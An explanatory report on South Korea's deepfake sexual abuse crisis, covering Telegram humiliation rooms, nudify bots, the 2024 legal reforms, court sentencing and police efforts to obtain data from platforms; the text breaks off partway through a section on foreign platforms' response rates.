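# South Korea's deepfake sexual abuse crisis and which AI safeguards help

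## How the abuse worked and how it came to light

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person, made with artificial intelligence (AI) or editing software without that person's consent. Between May and September 2024, South Koreans learned that schoolboys, university graduates and serving soldiers were making such images of women and girls they knew and trading the images in chat rooms on Telegram, a messaging app with servers abroad and a reputation for ignoring police requests. Koreans call the practice *jiin neungyok*, or acquaintance humiliation. The offender posts sexualised pictures of someone he knows, often with her name, school or address.

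Before 2024, Korean women already appeared in deepfake pornography far more often than women of other countries. *Gov't, public and parents on alert as deepfake sex crimes rise* (Woo, 2024) reports that Security Hero, an American cybersecurity firm, examined ten pornography sites and 85 video channels in 2023 and found that 53 percent of the people in the fakes were Korean. Most of them were singers and actresses, whereas users of the 2024 chat rooms targeted classmates, teachers, colleagues and relatives.

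### Spycams, Soranet and the Nth Room

Image-based sexual abuse in Korea began long before these rooms. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) divides three decades of it into four eras by the technology offenders used. In the late 1990s, they copied videotapes and advertised them on early computer networks. The best-known tape, from 1997, showed high school students assaulting a middle school girl, and a court put the girl herself on probation for making obscene material. From the mid-2000s, men used tiny cameras to film women secretly in toilets, changing rooms and trains. They uploaded this spycam footage, called *molka* in Korean, to file-sharing sites and other websites. Members of Soranet, a site with more than a million users over its lifetime, earned rank by uploading it. The content regulator, the state commission that reviews online material and has access to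 it blocked, tried more than 200 times to block Soranet, but its administrators kept moving it to new addresses, which they announced on Twitter. Soranet closed in 2016, after a campaign by feminist activists. Two years later, police found that the owners of several file-storage sites were profiting from uploads while secretly controlling the firms that victims paid to delete footage.

According to Human Rights Watch's *South Korea's Digital Sex Crime Deepfake Crisis* (2024), women held six protests that year under the slogan "My life is not your porn". The protests began because the authorities had jailed a woman for posting a nude photo of a man, an offence for which men usually went free. The government responded by broadening the offences and increasing the penalties. It also opened the state-run support centre, which removes images and helps victims.

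The Nth Room, a network of Telegram rooms, came next. Two university students working as a journalism team called Flame uncovered it in 2019. Offenders picked out girls who posted revealing pictures on anonymous accounts, threatened to expose them, and forced them to film increasingly violent material. The operators gave samples away in free rooms and sold the rest in paid ones. In 2020 Parliament passed a package of laws that, among many other things, made it a crime to fake or edit sexual images of someone, but abuse rooms remained on Telegram. By September 2022, *Sex crime chat room still near us, this time using deepfakes* (Lee, 2022) was describing rooms that shared and sold deepfakes, usually of an acquaintance or a celebrity. The era of AI-made images, the fourth in Cha and colleagues' scheme, was thus well under way and known to specialists two years before it became a national scandal.

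### From one university to hundreds of schools

The first of the 2024 cases began in the summer of 2021. A student in her twenties, whom reporters call Ruma, was at lunch when her phone filled with pictures of her face on naked bodies and screenshots of the Telegram room where dozens of people had seen them. Police warned her that Telegram was notorious for withholding user data, CNN reported in April 2025. They had closed other students' complaints after a few months because they had no suspect.

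So the victims went to Won Eun-ji, one of the two members of Team Flame. She entered the room posing as a man in his thirties and stayed friends with the main offender for about two years, according to Asia Economy's *Seoul National University Version of 'N-bunbang' Exposed*. He asked her for underwear, she agreed to hand it over, and police arrested him at the third meeting, on 3 April 2024. Police made the case public in May. They counted 61 victims, 12 of them from Seoul National University, the country's most prestigious, and more than 1,800 items, according to Asia Economy's *Seoul National University Version of 'n번방' Spreads to Law School*. That October, a court sentenced the main offender to ten years in prison, according to Cho's *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison over deepfakes*. CNN later reported that his final sentence was nine years.

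In August, reports of the abuse spread beyond one campus. On August 20, news reports said police were investigating a Telegram room that targeted women at Inha University and had run since 2020 with about 1,200 participants. Participants shared phone numbers and addresses along with explicit pictures. About 20 of the women reportedly belonged to a single student club, but a man arrested over the room in March had no link to the university, according to Lee, in *Police probe Telegram chat room sharing explicit photos of Inha University students*. On August 21, the Hankyoreh, a Seoul daily, tested a Telegram bot, an automated account that carries out requests, and found that it turned photographs of women into nudes for a channel of 227,000 users.

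People online were largely responsible for what followed. On 24 August an anonymous X user posted an alert about "another Nth Room". The post had drawn more than 18 million views by early September, according to Logically Facts' *A deluge of deepfakes prompts outrage in South Korea*. The next day another post listed hundreds of schools and universities with alleged victims. By the 26th one account collecting reports had listed 222 schools, 160 of them high schools. By then a middle school student had also published a map with more than 500 locations, which people opened three million times within a day.

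Those lists relied on school names that users had seen in the rooms or reported themselves, and Associated Press' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* noted in October that nobody had formally verified them. Cha and colleagues write that victims "were found in over 500 schools", but that figure matches the number of places on the student's map and probably comes from it, so it is too uncertain to treat as a count of confirmed cases. Some users also published lists of supposed offenders, and a mother of two received threats after one list included her Instagram account by mistake.

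Asia Economy's *Strip Female Soldiers and Destroy Them* reported that serving soldiers ran a chat room called "Military Supplies", a name that referred to their female colleagues. Its roughly 850 to 900 members sent in women's names, ranks, phone numbers and photos in uniform, and others made the fakes. The Hankyoreh counted at least 30 victims, according to Airforce Technology. *Military blocks internal photo access after identifying 24 victims* reported that the Defence Ministry found 24 victims across the military and blocked access to staff photos on its internal server.

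Girls and women began removing their own pictures from the internet, often on the advice of their schools. The Korea Times covered this in *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024). Others protested. On 30 August, activists in eye masks stood in Seoul's Gangnam district with posters calling the state an accomplice, and another rally followed in Jongno on 6 September. Later that month, a coalition of students from six women's universities brought 6,000 women to Hyehwa Station, where protesters against spycam crimes had gathered in 2018. They chanted "Punish creators, distributors, and viewers alike". By then, President Yoon Suk Yeol had ordered the police to eradicate the crime, and parliament was about to toughen the law.

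### How many people, in 2024

By 25 August 2024, 781 people had asked the support centre for help with deepfakes that year, and 288 of them (36.9 percent) were minors, according to The Korea Times' *Minors most vulnerable to deepfake sex crimes* (2024). The centre, which English-language newspapers then called the Advocacy Center for Online Sexual Abuse Victims, had seen 212 in all of 2022. The 2024 count ended on the day the list of schools appeared, so alarm over the list can explain little of the rise.

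Police numbers are harder to interpret. Police had received 812 reports by late September, 367 of them in the four weeks after a special crackdown began on 28 August, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). Some of the rooms had been open for years, so the jump probably reflects victims coming forward more than new offenders. Four in five of the 387 suspects police had caught were teenagers.

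Counts from schools also rose. The education ministry knew of 186 pupils and 10 teachers who were victims by 27 August, and of more than 900 pupils, teachers and other staff by early November. A teachers' union gathered about 520 cases in two days at the end of August. The union's count included people affected only indirectly, and all of these figures leave out women who never learned they had been targeted.

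### The tools behind the images

An image-generating model is a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. Developers train it with a program that works through an enormous collection of captioned pictures, adjusting the numbers until the model can turn random visual noise into a picture that fits a description. The same kind of model can also redraw part of an existing photograph. If someone uses it to undress a woman in a photo, the result combines her real face with a body generated from patterns in the training pictures, and does not show her actual body.

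Who can stop this depends on where the model runs and who runs it. A hosted AI service, such as ChatGPT, runs the model on the company's own computers, so the company can check a request, decline it or close the account. An open-weight model is one whose files the developer has published for anyone to download, alter and run on their own computer, where no company can check or decline their requests.

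A nudify tool is an app, website or chat bot that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual image. It may be built on either sort of model. Its operator could refuse requests as easily as any hosted service, but has no commercial reason to, because these images are what it sells. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Exploitation* cites an estimate by the network-analysis firm Graphika that millions of people visit more than 100 such websites each month. The Telegram bots of 2024 were nudify tools that people used through a chat window. Customers could not see which model a bot used, and the Hankyoreh's report on the 227,000-user channel did not identify it.

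Some fakes in the Korean cases did not need this kind of AI. The pictures Ruma received in 2021 combined her photographs with nude photos of strangers, which ordinary editing software could do. Cha and colleagues stress that offenders had been humiliating acquaintances this way for years. Making such images took skill and time until the bots made both unnecessary.

### From a profile picture to a threat

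An offender needed only one clothed photograph of the victim. The Daily Star's *Deepfake porn crisis batters South Korea schools* describes testimony that a teenage activist, Bang Seo-yoon, collected from victims, in which schoolboys repeatedly took harmless selfies from private Instagram accounts. Ruma's pictures came from her profile on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app, and the judgment in her case mentions photos from graduations, weddings and family gatherings. Gong (2024) reported in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* that other offenders secretly photographed women at home or in school. Privacy settings therefore gave limited protection. New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea* reports that a 12-year-old at a training session asked the teacher, Soojin Kim, whether someone could deepfake her from a private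 account.

A bot might then produce the fake image, or a person might make it for money or status. In the Seoul National University case, the main offender passed photographs to an accomplice, who made the fakes. Prosecutors charged the accomplice separately for this.

The fakes were made and shared in Telegram chat rooms that brought together people who knew the same woman. Koreans called them *gyeopjiin* rooms, from a word for a mutual acquaintance. A member posted a woman's personal details and waited for someone else who knew her. When one turned up, members made fakes from her social media photos, swapped them, and passed them on to separate "humiliation rooms". Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads* found ten regional rooms with a total of 8,397 members, and about 20,000 members once it added a nationwide room and rooms for particular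 universities. The number of individuals was probably lower, since some people will have been in several rooms. The regional rooms had smaller rooms under them for single districts and schools. Another room, with nearly 8,000 members, existed only to share links to the rest.

Applicants often had to commit an offence before they could join. Truthdig's *Inside South Korea's Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine* (2026), which draws on its reporter's time undercover in some of these spaces, found administrators who demanded a photograph of a woman the applicant knew, her age, job and home area, and an invented sexual story about her. One room required 300 illegal photos, according to Asia Economy's *Repeated Deletions and Quiz Creation... Deepfake Crimes Escalate to Evade Crackdown*. Applicants to the soldiers' room had to provide service records and prove they had sent a sexually harassing message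 to a female soldier whom the administrators had chosen. Cha and colleagues interpret these tests as a way of binding members together. Everybody had handed over something incriminating, which made the group feel safe, and each small step made the next one easier.

Some women never knew about the abuse because it stayed inside the room. In other cases, members contacted the victim directly. BBC's *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing Korean schools* (2024) opens with a student called Heejin, who found out from a stranger's Telegram message. Ruma's tormentor sent her the pictures, asked whether she was enjoying them, threatened to spread them further and taunted her by saying the police would never find him. In some rooms, Truthdig's reporter saw the fakes lead to the kind of coercion used in the Nth Room: members harassed a girl by phone and social media until she sent one real explicit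 video, then used that video to extort more.

Deepfakes could do serious harm without being realistic. One Seoul National University graduate told the Associated Press about fakes of her that were very crude and probably fooled few people. She developed panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder because dozens of people, some of whom she probably knew, had joined in the abuse. Chang Dahye, a researcher at the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice, told Gong that victims lose trust in everyone around them. Chang also thinks that most of the men who consume these images want to belittle women and win each other's approval by doing so, and that money or a grudge is behind only some cases. This is an expert's judgement rather than the result of a survey of offenders, but it is consistent with chat rooms that required insults for entry.

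### The business of the bots

The channel with 227,000 users worked differently from the humiliation rooms, although coverage often treated them as the same thing. Hankyoreh's *With a click, 220,000+ member Telegram room generates illegal deepfake porn* explained that users could not send each other messages or pictures there. A customer uploaded a photograph, received a fake within seconds, and could use it however he liked elsewhere. The newspaper also thought that the users probably came from many countries. One widely shared post on X compared the figure with the number of taxis in Korea to suggest that a woman was almost as likely to meet a sex criminal as to find a cab. The reporting does not support counting all 227,000 users as Korean offenders.

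Its pricing resembled that of mobile games. The first two images were free, and each one after that cost one "diamond", a token worth $0.49 (about 650 won). The smallest purchase was ten diamonds, so the first payment was at least $4.90. Users paid only in cryptocurrency. They could also earn diamonds by inviting friends, which gave users without money a reason to recruit others. Kim and Cho (2024) tested a bot a week later and reported in *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn* that it had the same minimum purchase and price per photo. Higher payments bought sharper pictures and removed the bot's watermark.

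Other published prices differ, partly because they describe different services and partly because of an error. The dollar figures in the last column below use about 1,330 won to the dollar, the rate implied by the Hankyoreh's conversion.

| Source | What the customer bought | Price in won | Dollars as printed | Dollars at 1,330 won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hankyoreh | One image | 650 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
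| Woo, quoting Won Eun-ji | One credit | 2,650 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| Woo, quoting Won Eun-ji | One video (five credits) | 13,260 | none given | 9.97 |
| Cha and colleagues | One image | 2,000 | 12 | 1.50 |
| Cha and colleagues | One video | 13,000 | 10 | 9.77 |

An image cost between about $0.50 and $1.50, and a video about $10. Cha and colleagues give "USD 12" for an image, which cannot be right because an image would then cost more than a video. Two thousand won was about $1.50. Elsewhere in the same article they give 650 won, or $0.49, which agrees with the Hankyoreh. Schoolchildren could afford these prices, and those who could not were able to earn credits by recruiting others. Won described teenagers advertising the rooms for this reason.

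The operators may also have earned money from advertising. Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, told Kim and Cho that Telegram paid the owners of channels with more than 1,000 subscribers half of the advertising revenue. Seo Hye-jin of the Korean Women Lawyers Association compared the incentive to a Ponzi scheme because it rewarded owners for drawing in more members. Nobody has published accounts for any of these bots, so their earnings are unknown. At the end of August 2024, police were investigating eight of the bots, while a search for "deepfake" on Telegram brought up hundreds of channels and chats. Seo said that these formed and vanished too fast to count.

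Customers could also become suppliers. Cha and colleagues recount a 2021 case in which a middle school student paid someone online for a fake sexual image of two 15-year-old girls. He then learned to make such images himself, produced 177, and sold them on Telegram.

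## The case for punishing makers, sharers and viewers

The women who gathered at Hyehwa Station in September 2024 wanted the state to punish everyone who makes, shares or views sexual deepfakes. According to Cha and colleagues, they blamed lawmakers for weak statutes, courts for lenient sentences and police for a lack of will. On this view, the rooms grew because joining them carried almost no risk. A man could make a fake for himself, or collect and watch other people's, without committing a crime. If he did break the law, the police might well not find him, and a judge would probably not jail him.

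Baek and Park (2025) similarly argue in *Gyeonggi Province's Response to Deepfake Sex Crimes* that timid enforcement made offenders bolder, because they felt sure they would not be caught and expected a light penalty if they were. Many victims also thought the police would fail, and did not report.

### What prosecutors could not charge before 2024

In March 2020, South Korea's parliament created the country's first offence aimed at sexual deepfakes by adding Article 14-2 to the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. Gong reported that someone who made a fake broke this law only if he made it "for the purpose of dissemination". Prosecutors therefore had to prove what he meant to do with the image, which was often the hardest part of the case. Even a man who had made hundreds of fakes of his classmates could say they were for his own use. A 2024 study by Han Min-kyung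 of 124 first-instance judgments under the article, cited by Baek and Park, found that intent to distribute was decisive for a conviction and that judges interpreted the requirement strictly.

In 2022, the law did not punish people for watching or possessing sexual deepfakes. *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* (Jo and Jang, 2022) described a man who had put his former girlfriend's face on another body, spread the videos on Instagram and sent repeated messages to her phone. Police could arrest him, but not the people who watched the videos. Yet it had been a crime since May 2020 to possess or watch real footage that someone had filmed secretly.

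Another gap was that Article 14-3 of the same act, which sets a heavy penalty for using sexual footage to threaten someone, did not cover fakes before the reform. Prosecutors had to use some other law to charge an offender who threatened to send a fake to a woman's family, even though he could do as much damage as one with a real video.

### The offences since October 2024

Parliament's legislation committee approved a bill on 25 September with support from both the ruling and opposition parties, according to Asia Economy's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). The amended act came into force on 16 October, less than eight weeks after the lists of schools appeared online.

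The table lists the statutory penalties as Baek and Park reproduce them. The right-hand column comes from a separate law that protects children and teenagers from sexual offences. That law covers sexual exploitation material of minors, and the government's deepfake measures included changes to it.

| Conduct | Sexual deepfake (Articles 14-2 and 14-3) | Sexual exploitation material of a minor |
|---|---|---|
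| Making | Up to 7 years, or a fine of up to 50 million won | 5 years to life |
| Sharing | Up to 7 years, or a fine of up to 50 million won | At least 3 years |
| Sharing for profit | At least 3 years, if online | At least 5 years |
| Possessing, buying or viewing | Up to 3 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won | At least 1 year |
| Threatening someone with it | At least 1 year | At least 3 years |
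| Forcing someone to act through such a threat | At least 3 years | At least 5 years |

Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a maker meant to distribute the material. They must show that the maker altered a picture, video or recording of a person's face, body or voice against that person's will, in a form that could cause "sexual desire or shame". Sharing is a separate offence, even if the person agreed to the editing but not to the distribution. Habitual offenders can receive penalties up to 50% higher for making or sharing.

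The maximum fine for viewing is 30 million won, or about $22,600 at the 2024 exchange rate. *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Seungmin Lee, 2025) incorrectly gives it as 50 million won, which is the maximum for making or sharing.

These penalties for making, sharing and viewing match those for secret filming in Article 14. Parliament therefore treated fakes as seriously as real footage, which was much of what the protesters had wanted. The penalties for threats are heavier. A judge may fine someone who makes a deepfake, but threatening a person with one carries at least a year in prison.

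In April 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) decided whether the possession offence applies to deepfakes saved before the law changed. In May 2019, before Korea had any deepfake offence, the defendant had put the face of a woman in his university department on a picture of a stranger's bare breasts. By the end of 2020 he had stored 195 fakes, which were still on his devices when investigators seized the devices in December 2024. A lower court acquitted him of possessing the fakes, reasoning that he would have had to do something new after the law changed to keep or strengthen his control over the files.

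The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that possession is a continuing offence, which lasts from the moment someone knowingly takes control of such a file until he gives it up. The offence therefore covered the two months after 16 October 2024, when possession became a crime, but not the years before. The justices unanimously sent the case back for a new decision. Anyone who still has fakes from the years when keeping them was legal therefore risks prosecution unless they delete them.

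Some conduct remains outside Article 14-2. Baek and Park describe offenders who post a woman's ordinary photo and personal details next to a sex video of somebody else, so that people assume she is in it. Neither file is altered, so the article does not apply, although the damage may be as great as a deepfake's. The article is also written for offenders who start from a recording of the victim, and Baek and Park warn that AI can increasingly depict a particular person without one.

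Under the present wording, the test is whether an image could arouse desire or shame. Han instead proposes an offence based on a person's right not to be made into a sexual object against her will, which would bring the law closer to what victims describe. The criminologist Chang Dahye told Gong that the law had developed piecemeal, always leaving a gap between what victims experience as harm and what courts recognise as crime.

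### Police inside the rooms

New offences achieve little if police cannot identify the people committing them. Officers who wanted to observe a chat room from inside often had to pass its entry test. Parliament allowed undercover investigation of sexual offences against minors from September 2021, following the Nth Room case. In November 2024 it voted to extend the power to cases with adult victims, and 272 of the 273 members present voted in favour, according to Daum News' *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024). The extension took effect in June 2025.

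Police can use this power in two ways. They can conceal that they are police, and since October 2024 the child-protection law has let them seek approval for this afterwards, which helps when a chat room may close before the paperwork is complete. They can also use a false identity, which requires a court's permission. Officers with that permission can post fabricated material to get past a chat room's entry test, according to Lee Tae-hoon's (2026) report for the Busan broadcaster KNN, *Police Officer Who Made Sexual Exploitation Material Was Hired Despite a Sex-Crime Record*.

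Police carried out 377 undercover operations in the six months from 17 November 2025, arresting 181 people and holding 17 of them in custody, according to NewsTomato's *Police Arrest 1,506 for Cyber Sexual Violence* (2026). The operations covered all kinds of online sexual offences, not only deepfakes. They produced about 12 percent of the arrests in that period's crackdown, so most arrests came about in other ways.

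Lee Tae-hoon reports about 1,500 operations, 2,800 arrests and 160 people in custody since 2021. That is nearly two arrests per operation, compared with about one arrest for every two operations in the recent six months. Infiltrations can take months, so many of the operations that began in early 2026 may not have led to arrests by May. The lower rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the method is becoming less effective.

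### The officer from the traffic division

Infiltrating Telegram rooms can identify suspects, but it is slow, as a case from Busan shows. In December 2025, Busan police learned of a room where members were sharing sexual deepfakes. A court approved an undercover investigation, and an officer joined the room under a false identity and monitored it for several months. By July 2026, investigators had identified one suspected distributor, a serving police officer in the traffic division of Dongdaemun Police Station in Seoul.

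Police searched his belongings in August under a warrant that cited only three deepfakes. They found about 5,600 images and videos on his devices, according to *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026). These included roughly 2,600 deepfakes, 1,600 items of child sexual abuse material and 1,300 illegally filmed videos. Police allege that he used AI apps to make more than 400 of the deepfakes himself, all of people he knew, and that he secretly filmed women. They arrested him on 16 September. He has reportedly confessed, and prosecutors have since indicted him, as Edaily's *Serving Police Officer Indicted in Custody* (2026) reported on 6 October. Investigators are pursuing dozens of other members of the room and have identified many of them.

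Prosecutors had already investigated him for illegal filming in 2021. They gave him a suspended indictment, which Korean law allows when prosecutors believe a suspect committed an offence but see reasons not to bring him to trial. Police allege that he began making deepfakes in March 2022. The force hired him in April 2024 because the records it checks for applicants do not show suspended indictments. Police now want to change the law so that the records include them.

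Supporters of tougher enforcement can draw most of their argument from this case. Without the infiltration, police would probably not have found him. The possession offence means he can answer for all 2,600 deepfakes, not only those that prosecutors can prove he made or shared. If the charges are true, the leniency of 2021 also had bad consequences, because he went on to harm many more women.

But the case also raises doubts about whether tougher laws deter offenders. Jung reports that the police officer allegedly shared dozens of deepfakes between August 2025 and April 2026, after parliament had raised the penalties, made possession a crime and extended undercover powers to cases with adult victims. As an officer, he had every reason to know that the law had changed, but he may have thought that nobody would catch him.

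### What the courts have done

Baek and Park bring together three counts of sentences for deepfake offences. Kim Nam-hee, a member of parliament, obtained one from the courts. The researchers Han Min-kyung and Jo Hye-min compiled the other two from written judgments. A suspended sentence is a prison term that the offender does not serve unless he reoffends within a set period.

| Count | Cases | Prison | Suspended sentence | Fine |
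|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's office, June 2020 to June 2024 | 87 defendants | 28% | 39% | 16% |
| Han, published 2024 | 129 defendants | 22% | 49% | not given |
| Jo, published 2025 | 152 judgments | 43% | 47% | 7% |

All three support the protesters' complaint about the courts. In each, suspended sentences were more common than prison, and Han found that fewer than a quarter of defendants went to prison. Jo found that judges gave more weight to facts about the offender, such as a clean record, than to facts about the victim. Chang told Gong that many judges consider the damage less severe than in sexual violence with physical contact.

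The share of prison sentences in Jo's count is almost twice that in Han's, but this does not show that judges have become stricter. Baek and Park give no dates for Jo's sample, and Jo and Han may have selected their judgments differently. Even in December 2025, Baek and Park had no count limited to offences under the new law. Long sentences like the one in the Seoul National University case do not show how judges will sentence an ordinary case with a few images and one victim. The Supreme Court's possession case does not show how judges will treat people who only watched, because the defendant also faced charges of distributing deepfakes and selling sexual material of minors.

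Even less is known about what happens to teenagers, who make up most of the suspects. Police caught 506 people for deepfake offences between January and 25 October 2024, and 411 of them were teenagers. Of these, 78 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment in Korea. The Supreme Court's *Sentencing Guidelines for Digital Sex Crimes* (2021) apply only to defendants aged 19 or over, so stricter guidelines would not directly affect the largest group of suspects.

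Jo could identify only about 16 percent of the offenders in the judgments as teenagers, although teenagers made up 61 to 81 percent of suspects each year from 2021 to 2024. Some of the gap comes from Jo's method, which relied on judges mentioning a defendant's youth as a reason for leniency. Most of it is probably because many teenage suspects do not reach an adult criminal court. Some will go to a juvenile court, which can order supervision or education instead of punishment, and prosecutors will drop other cases.

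### Would tougher penalties deter anyone?

A penalty deters someone only if he knows about it and thinks he may face it. There are doubts about both.

When the cabinet approved the amendment in October 2024, the government said that many offenders were teenagers who did not realise that making and distributing such images was a serious crime, according to Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*. Raising the maximum sentence from five years to seven would not deter a boy who thinks he is playing a prank. It is hard to know how many offenders were unaware, since suspects have a reason to claim ignorance.

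The risk of arrest was also low. Gong reported that police made arrests in 48 percent of cases of fake sexual material in 2023, far below the rate for other digital sexual offences. Baek and Park report that police suspended 38.2 percent of investigations under Article 14-2 that year, compared with about 10.9 percent for all digital sex crimes.

This weakened the threat of prison. At the rates in the table, roughly 11 to 21 of every 100 reported cases would have ended in prison if police made an arrest in 48 of them and every suspect stood trial as an adult. The true number must have been lower, because many suspects were too young to be tried as adults and prosecutors do not charge everyone. The share would be lower still if it included cases that victims never reported or never knew about.

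On these figures, finding more offenders would probably do more than lengthening their sentences, because a longer maximum makes no difference to someone whose case police have closed. If police had caught nine in ten offenders instead of about half, the chance of prison would have almost doubled with no change in the law.

Supporters of the reform reasonably reply that the new offences also make offenders easier to find. Police who have evidence of a few shared images can now search a phone and bring charges for everything on it. They can also infiltrate closed rooms, and Telegram began handing over some users' data in late 2024. In a case that Baek and Park recount, police finally arrested 15 men over the Inha University fakes, showing that even a Telegram room offered its members limited protection.

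They can also argue that laws influence what people consider wrong, as well as deterring them. If teenagers think deepfakes are a prank, one reason may be that until 2024 it was legal to make them privately and to watch them. In an education ministry survey that November, 44 percent of pupils thought offenders acted because they did not expect anyone to find out, and 38 percent because punishment was weak. These are pupils' guesses about other people's motives, but they are consistent with the protesters' theory.

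The argument for punishing viewers is the most distinctive part of the case, because it could reduce abuse by shrinking the audience as well as by making people fear prison. Members of the humiliation rooms wanted each other's approval, so the audience was part of the abuse. If enough members left because watching had become a crime, those who remained would have fewer people to impress. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet. Police reported fewer deepfake offences in the six months to May 2026 than a year earlier, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the viewing offence contributed.

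### Objections to punishing viewers

Some legal scholars worry that the new offences reach too far. Baek and Park summarise a 2025 article by Jeong Kyung-hwan, who accepts that the state may punish abusive images but wants it to define them more precisely. People also use image-editing AI for creative work, and a vague offence could discourage them. Jeong asks parliament to specify what counts as sexual exploitation material, how much editing the offence requires, whether viewers must be able to recognise the victim, and what the offender must have intended. Jeong also thinks the law should distinguish how much blame belongs to each person who supplies the photo, orders the fake, makes it or passes it on.

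Article 14-2 applies only to recordings of a real person that are altered sexually and against that person's will, so it does not cover drawings of invented characters. With those limits, little valuable expression seems to be at risk in the Korean cases, in which men degraded women they knew. But the article contains no exception for satire, or for journalists or researchers who keep fakes as evidence. Anyone who went undercover today, as Won Eun-ji did, and saved the fakes they saw would have to rely on general legal defences. Choi Jin-eung, whose 2024 study Baek and Park also cite, recommended that deepfake laws spell out their exemptions, which would solve this problem without weakening the offence.

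Proportionality is a more serious worry, especially for young people. Three years in prison is a long sentence for looking at a picture, and some people see these images without seeking them out. In the education ministry's survey, 4.7 percent of pupils had seen a sexual deepfake, and about one in nine of those had seen it because a friend showed them on a phone. The Supreme Court holds that possession begins when someone knowingly takes control of a file, which should protect a person who receives one without knowing what it is. It is less clear what protects a pupil who looks at a friend's screen for a few seconds and realises what is on it.

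For images of adults, judges can deal with this in sentencing, since the law sets no minimum and allows a fine. They have less room when the victim is a minor, because the child-protection law sets a minimum of one year in prison for viewing sexual exploitation material and doesn't allow a fine. That penalty may suit an adult who collects such material, but many of the people who see fakes of schoolgirls are the girls' classmates.

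## The case for making platforms remove images and identify offenders

Police spent several months inside a chat room before they identified the officer from Dongdaemun. The company that runs such a room usually has a phone number or internet address for every account from the start, and it can delete a picture within minutes. Many people who work on these crimes therefore want more pressure on platforms. Lee Yoon-ho, a professor of police administration, argued in The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* that the government should require companies to build systems that stop criminals from exploiting their services.

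A fake does more damage as more people see, save and repost it, and much of this happens early. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. Convicting the maker a year later does not remove the copies. Offenders are also numerous and hard to find, whereas the humiliation rooms of 2024 depended on a single company.

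When a service removes an image, nobody can see it there. If Korean internet providers block the site instead, people in Korea cannot open it, but the image stays online. Police may be able to identify the offender if the service hands over user data, but that does not take the image down.

### How Telegram changed

For years, Telegram did little to help Korea remove images or identify offenders. Refusing became riskier around the end of August 2024, when French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, over the company's failure to answer requests from the authorities, and Korean police opened a preliminary investigation into whether the company itself had abetted deepfake crimes.

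On 3 September, the content regulator announced that Telegram had deleted 25 items at its request. The company's East Asia representative apologised by email for miscommunication and supplied an address for future requests, according to The Korea Times' *Telegram apologizes for handling of deepfake porn content in Korea*. Later that month, Telegram and the regulator met for two days at a secret location. Telegram promised "zero tolerance" of illegal content and agreed to a second hotline with staff always on call, as Asia Business Daily's *Changed Telegram Meets with Korea Communications Standards Commission* reported. Between 3 and 25 September, it deleted all 148 items the regulator asked it to remove, a small number given that the Seoul National University case alone involved more than 1,800.

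Police request user data separately from these deletions, which did not identify anyone. By early 2025, police and Telegram were exchanging about three inquiries and replies a day, and Telegram answered within 24 hours. At the end of June 2025, police said that Telegram had answered more than 95 percent of their requests since October 2024 and supplied over 1,000 sets of data, according to The Star's *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations*.

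The data included subscriber details and logs of IP addresses, the numbers that internet providers assign to connections. Police can give a Korean provider the address and time of a login, and the provider's records may show which customer was online. They can do this even if Telegram never knew the user's name, and without reading anybody's messages.

The Korea Times linked the change to Durov's arrest, and worldwide figures support that explanation. Telegram gave authorities around the world data on 22,777 users in the first three months of 2025, compared with 5,826 in the same months of 2024, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. Korea therefore seems to have benefited from a policy change that affected many countries at once. Korean pressure may have sped up the change, but Korea could lose Telegram's help again if it depends on the company's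 goodwill. Choung Wan, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told The Korea Times that Korean police have no direct jurisdiction over overseas platforms and can only request cooperation.

### The case with 234 victims

Police soon used Telegram's data to arrest Kim Nok-wan, whom they had been unable to catch for years. From May 2020 to January 2025, he ran a Telegram group that called itself the Vigilante Corps. He was the "pastor" and senior members were "evangelists". They found victims on social media, drew them to Telegram, and used their secrets to blackmail them into sexual abuse.

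Seoul police counted 234 male and female victims, 159 of them minors. The Doctor's Room, the best-known part of the Nth Room case, had 73. When police announced the case in January 2025, they had caught Kim and 13 other members, according to the legal newspaper Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo. The Korea Times described it as the first case in which Korean police caught an offender using information from Telegram.

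Police also identified another 73 suspects, most of whom had allegedly made deepfakes of people they knew and given them to the group in return for entry to an "acquaintance humiliation" room. They had caught 40 of these suspects by January 2025. One had been in custody since April 2023, almost two years before Kim's arrest. Police therefore already had someone on the edge of the network, but it seems they could not trace its leader until Telegram cooperated.

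A Seoul court sentenced Kim to life in prison in November 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence on 10 September 2026, as Choi (2026) reported in *'Pastor' Kim Nok-wan, leader of a 'sexual-exploitation vigilante group'*. Kim's crimes included organising a criminal group, producing more than 1,700 items of exploitation material and sexually assaulting children himself, so his sentence doesn't indicate what an ordinary deepfake offender would receive. His arrest, however, is good evidence for the value of user data.

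### Why 95 percent and 58 percent can both be true

Foreign platforms as a whole have a much worse record than Telegram of responding to Korean police. Police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58 percent, according to *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026). The article covers a forum that Amnesty International Korea held in August 2026.

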